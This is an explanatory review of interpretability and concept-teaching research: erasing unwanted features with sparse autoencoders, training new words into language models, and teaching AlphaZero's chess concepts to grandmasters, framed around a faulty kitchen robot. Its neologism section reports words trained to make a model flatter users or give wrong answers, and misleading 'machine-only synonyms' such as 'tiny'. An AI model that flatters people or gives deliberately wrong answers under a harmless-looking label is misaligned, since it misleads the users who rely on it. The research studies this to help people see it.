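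The researchers made these judgements themselves, and the question was easy because gender is a familiar concept and nobody needs it to tell a nurse from a professor. An inspector studying the robot that drops mugs at the right end of the counter might find a feature that represents the left end. But the robot needs the mug's position, and the fault lies in how the policy uses it, so the inspector could not simply call position irrelevant and remove it.

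Later tests of the method mostly did not involve people. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied it to a small and a larger language model, with another language model as the judge, and again reduced the effect of an unwanted cue. Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge seems to have made little difference to which SAEs did well. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced human judgement with a program that picks the features most responsible for predicting gender. These results support removing features as a method of repair. But a program can look for gender features only if someone has already identified gender as the problem, so they provide little evidence about whether people can find an unknown cause.

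*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), an earlier project with image classifiers, had a person look for unknown causes. A machine learning researcher inspected the ten main components of the network's activity for each ImageNet class and marked a component if an artificial picture that activated it and five training photographs all showed an object that didn't belong to the class, and if a heat map highlighted mainly that object. After a second person checked the marked components, 322 remained, from 233 classes.

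This is good evidence that people can recognise unwanted cues they had not thought of beforehand. It doesn't show how many they miss, because the second person checked only what the first had marked. The criteria also require a visible object, which excludes cues such as blur or brightness.

Robot policies give an inspector less to judge. When Ahmed and colleagues applied their naming rule to π0.5 on a physical robot, they found names for only four decisions in the part of one layer where they looked for upcoming actions. Removing features can also do damage. In tests by Jin and colleagues, removing a single highly ranked feature from π0.5's action expert caused almost complete failure.

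### Teaching a model new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and models need new words for concepts they don't yet share, much as chess players developed "fork" and "pin" over many games and discussions. They consider long descriptions a poor substitute. Once a quality has a name, a person could ask for an answer that has it "but short".

Hewitt and colleagues also think a new word can keep people from mistaking a model's concept for a familiar human one. Researchers at OpenAI once found a unit in a language model whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give such a concept its own label, because it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They reject the idea that larger models will share all human concepts, since models that outperform people may develop concepts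 that people don't have.

Language models represent each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word to the vocabulary, use it in instructions, and adjust only its numbers until the model gives the kind of answer they want. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when the new word isn't used.

One of the new words controlled the length of answers. Google's model Gemma never gave test answers of the right length when the instruction asked for 400 to 600 words, or for 600 to 1,000. Many more answers had the right length when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the instruction. Another word produced variety. Someone guessing a number from 1 to 9 at random has a 69 per cent chance (1 − (8/9)¹⁰) of hitting a chosen number within ten guesses. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so its chance was only about 20 per cent even after 100 guesses. The new word raised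 that chance substantially.

The researchers used these two words to teach human concepts to a model, and a third to find out which answers Gemma rates as good. They trained the third word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is modest, but one of the "not good" answers was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits the low ratings Gemma often gave its own refusals.

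### When a new word misleads people

A person still has to find out what a model's word means. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) trained words for seven simple concepts, asked the model to explain each word, and then put each explanation into a prompt in place of the word. The table shows the size of the effect, where 100 per cent means as strong as in the training examples.

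| What the word was trained to produce | Trained word | Long explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long explanations usually worked well, even though the training included no descriptions of the concepts. But another model wrote these explanations by summarising answers to a questionnaire, so they may reflect some of the trained model's behaviour as well as its account of that behaviour.

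Some of the one-word synonyms would mislead a person. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of the word that produced single sentences, it suggested "lack", among others. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened responses from a different Google model. For the word that produced wrong answers, the best synonym was "tiny". A user who trusted "tiny" would expect a short answer and might not check whether it was correct.

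Hewitt and colleagues call these "machine-only synonyms". Their test measures whether an explanation has the right effect on a model. It doesn't measure whether the explanation helps a person predict what the model will do, which is what a robot's owner needs.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a concept from examples, without a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in the chess program AlphaZero that human players might not have. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with weaker ones and looked for a direction v in its internal activity that was stronger along the preferred one:

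minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ is the activity at step t of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is the activity at the same step of a weaker one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, keeps most entries at zero.

This produced many candidates, so the researchers tried teaching each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero. In positions that illustrate the concept, this version rarely chose the same moves as the final version. The teaching test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then rejected 27.1 per cent of the rest because activity from human games could account for them about as well as activity from AlphaZero's own games. About 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

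Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
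| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's standard error suggests. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but whole-number changes that fit the reported counts would give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be statistically significant, though less clearly so.

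The study had no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They think the latter is less likely with players who constantly search for unusual ideas.

One puzzle shows how intricate these concepts can be. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent to move a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move exposed the opponent's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. The researchers describe the concept behind this puzzle, but say that their description may not capture it fully and that it is not clear exactly what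 the puzzle has in common with another based on the same concept.

The grandmasters never received names for the concepts, so the study supports teaching with well-chosen examples more directly than teaching with new words. The participants were also some of the best players in the world. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new concept has to be within reach of what the learner already knows. A robot's owner may also be unable or unwilling to study dozens of examples to understand one fault. The study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers discarded most candidates before any person saw them. Some may have been too intricate to teach, and others may not have been real concepts.

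### Matching the remedy to the failure

The remedies should help with different faults. The table applies them to the kitchen robot and to the patterns in photographs that classifiers can use but people can't see. Its entries are predictions because none of these studies tested the remedies on a household robot.

| Cause of the failure | Listed concepts | Judging internal features | Learning a new concept |
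|---|---|---|---|
| Mug's position | Show that the arm uses it, but it can't be removed | Could reveal a feature for one end of the counter | Not needed |
| Lamp's reflection | Help only if someone lists it, and the detector may still depend on it | Most promising, because a glazed mug, a ladle and a wet plate would appear together | Helps people remember and report the fault |
| Camera's viewpoint | Exclude it only if the detector works from every angle | Could reveal features tied to one camera | Not needed |
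| Pattern that people can't see | Could keep it out if nothing leaks | Unlikely to help | May be impossible |

Even a perfect diagnosis of how a policy relies on position would leave most of the repair to do. Deleting the opponent's paddle was enough in Pong because the agent could play by watching the ball, but an arm can't reach for a mug without information about the mug's location. The robot would need demonstrations with mugs in more places, like the varied layouts that helped the physical arm in Chen and colleagues' tests.
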